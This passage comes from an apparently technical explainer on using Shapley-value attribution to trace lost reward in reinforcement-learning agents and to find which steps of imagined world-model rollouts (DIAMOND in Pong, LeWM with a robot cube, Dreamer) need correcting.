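In most of the experiments, an ordinary game serves as the world model and a modified version as the real environment. In one game of Pong, 15 random blackouts of the screen cut the agent's score from 21 to 15. The method attributed the loss to two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311. The first led to a lost point 64 steps later.

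The method explained 100% of the shortfall at every episode length in Pong, but this figure is less meaningful than it seems because Li and colleagues removed the smallest number of blackouts from the top of their own ranking that restored the score. It is more informative that they had to remove only one or two of the 10 or 20 blackouts.

In a grid world, a fixed penalty was subtracted at up to five random steps, so the correct answer was known in advance. The method found exactly those steps in episodes of up to a million steps, with at most 16,916 reruns. The penalties had no effect on later steps, so this experiment tests how efficiently the method searches but not whether it can trace delayed effects.

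### Repairing imagined rollouts

When Li and colleagues first published the method in May 2026, they left learned world models to future work. The November version applies it to imagined rollouts from DIAMOND in Pong and from LeWM in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Both models' predictions were usually too optimistic. LeWM predicted success in 21 of 23 episodes that failed.

These models have no planted errors to find, so Li and colleagues tested the rankings by repair. They let the world model run, pasted in real transitions at the highest-ranked steps, and counted how many they needed before the predicted outcome matched the real one. They ranked Shapley shares either by size or with those in the direction of the gap first. For comparison, they also ranked steps by how wrong the model's next prediction was when it started from real observations. These are the average numbers of transitions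 needed, with each transition in the cube task covering five actions:

| Ranking | DIAMOND in Pong | LeWM with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley share, direction of the gap first | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| Shapley share, by size | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Image prediction error | 6.0 | Not available |
| Latent prediction error | 7.3 | 6.4 |

The paper's main comparison uses the better Shapley ranking for each model. With the other ranking, the advantage over image error in Pong almost disappears, and LeWM does worse than it does with latent error. Even the better ranking does not clearly beat image error in Pong ($p=0.15$) or latent error in the cube task ($p=0.065$). It also takes a lot of computation, averaging 4,371 reruns per rollout in Pong, whereas prediction error needs one model call per step.

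Interactions explain some of the difficulty. In the cube task, they were as large as the shares. Pasting in the transition ranked first by share size closed none of the gap on average, so a large share doesn't guarantee that correcting that step alone will help.

It also doesn't show that the model made its original mistake there. In one Pong rollout, the imagined ball passes the opponent at step 66, and the agent wins a point that it did not win in the real game. Pasting in the real transition at any single step from 61 to 66 restores the correct score. Yet when the model predicted those steps from real frames, its errors were only 2 to 5 times the median, compared with 14 times at step 70, after the false point. The imagined game had already drifted, and the pasted frame moved the ball back to its real position. The shares identified a good place for a correction, but the earlier drift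 may have had another source.

A driving example shows the same pattern. A world model turned a red traffic light green, and the imagined car drove off. Pasting in 0.8 seconds of images from near the start kept the car stationary. Yet when the model predicted from the real state during that period, it kept the light red. The error appeared only when the model continued from its own images. Li and colleagues suggest more training data from those moments as a remedy, but this might not help unless the model is also trained to continue from its own predictions.

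Matching the outcome is also a weak test of the rollout itself. In the repaired Pong game, the score was right, but the model lost track of the ball instead of showing it bounce back.

### From timesteps to internal variables

None of these designs requires guessing in advance where a network stores a variable. But changing only a network's inputs can't distinguish internal programs whose outputs always match, such as Up-Down and Up-Up.

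Pasting a real transition into a world model changes the model's state, much like a one-shot edit. The paste replaces DIAMOND's newest frame or LeWM's whole latent state, so it shows that something at that step mattered but not whether it was the ball's position or velocity. To distinguish them, an experimenter could follow Kim and Park's design, using an alignment map to replace only one variable at a time and calculating a share for each variable at each step.

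The Shapley shares would need careful interpretation because they depend on whether the network carries a swapped velocity forward. For example, a moving object might start with $v=1$, and the experimenter might swap in $v=2$ before some of the five steps. If the network carries the new velocity forward, the earliest swap determines the final position and later ones add nothing. The shares for the five steps, in order, are then 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20. If the network restores the old velocity after every step, each swap lasts for one step and every share is 1.

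Separate one-shot edits would show this difference more simply, with five edited runs instead of 31. Their effects would be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the first network and 1 each time in the second. Shapley shares are worth the extra runs when single edits fail, for example because the network keeps two copies of a variable and can use either one. The fast search by halves may not help much, since a variable that the network carries forward can matter at every step.

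In a Dreamer model, the experimenter would also have to decide what counts as a real transition. Replacing only $z_t$ leaves the drift in $h_t$, on which $z_t$ depends. Replacing both with the state from the real history removes all the earlier drift too, so the effect measured for that step may include correcting errors from earlier steps. The reruns should also share their random draws, as they did in the DIAMOND experiments.

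Kekić and colleagues' method would take fewer resources to run in a world model than in a real environment, and the experimenter could shift the recurrent state as well as the actions. However, the uniqueness proof wouldn't apply directly to Dreamer, because $h_t$ has no noise of its own and $z_t$ is categorical, so one can't simply add a number to it.

As of late 2026, researchers have applied Shapley attribution to imagined rollouts, but apparently not to Dreamer or to separate internal variables. No published study appears to have used causal reduction or an interventionally trained surrogate to explain a learned world model's rollouts. The two-disc network would be a natural first case for a surrogate. An experimenter could fit the surrogate to rollouts with velocity edits at random steps, then test it on edits made at later steps or just before a collision.
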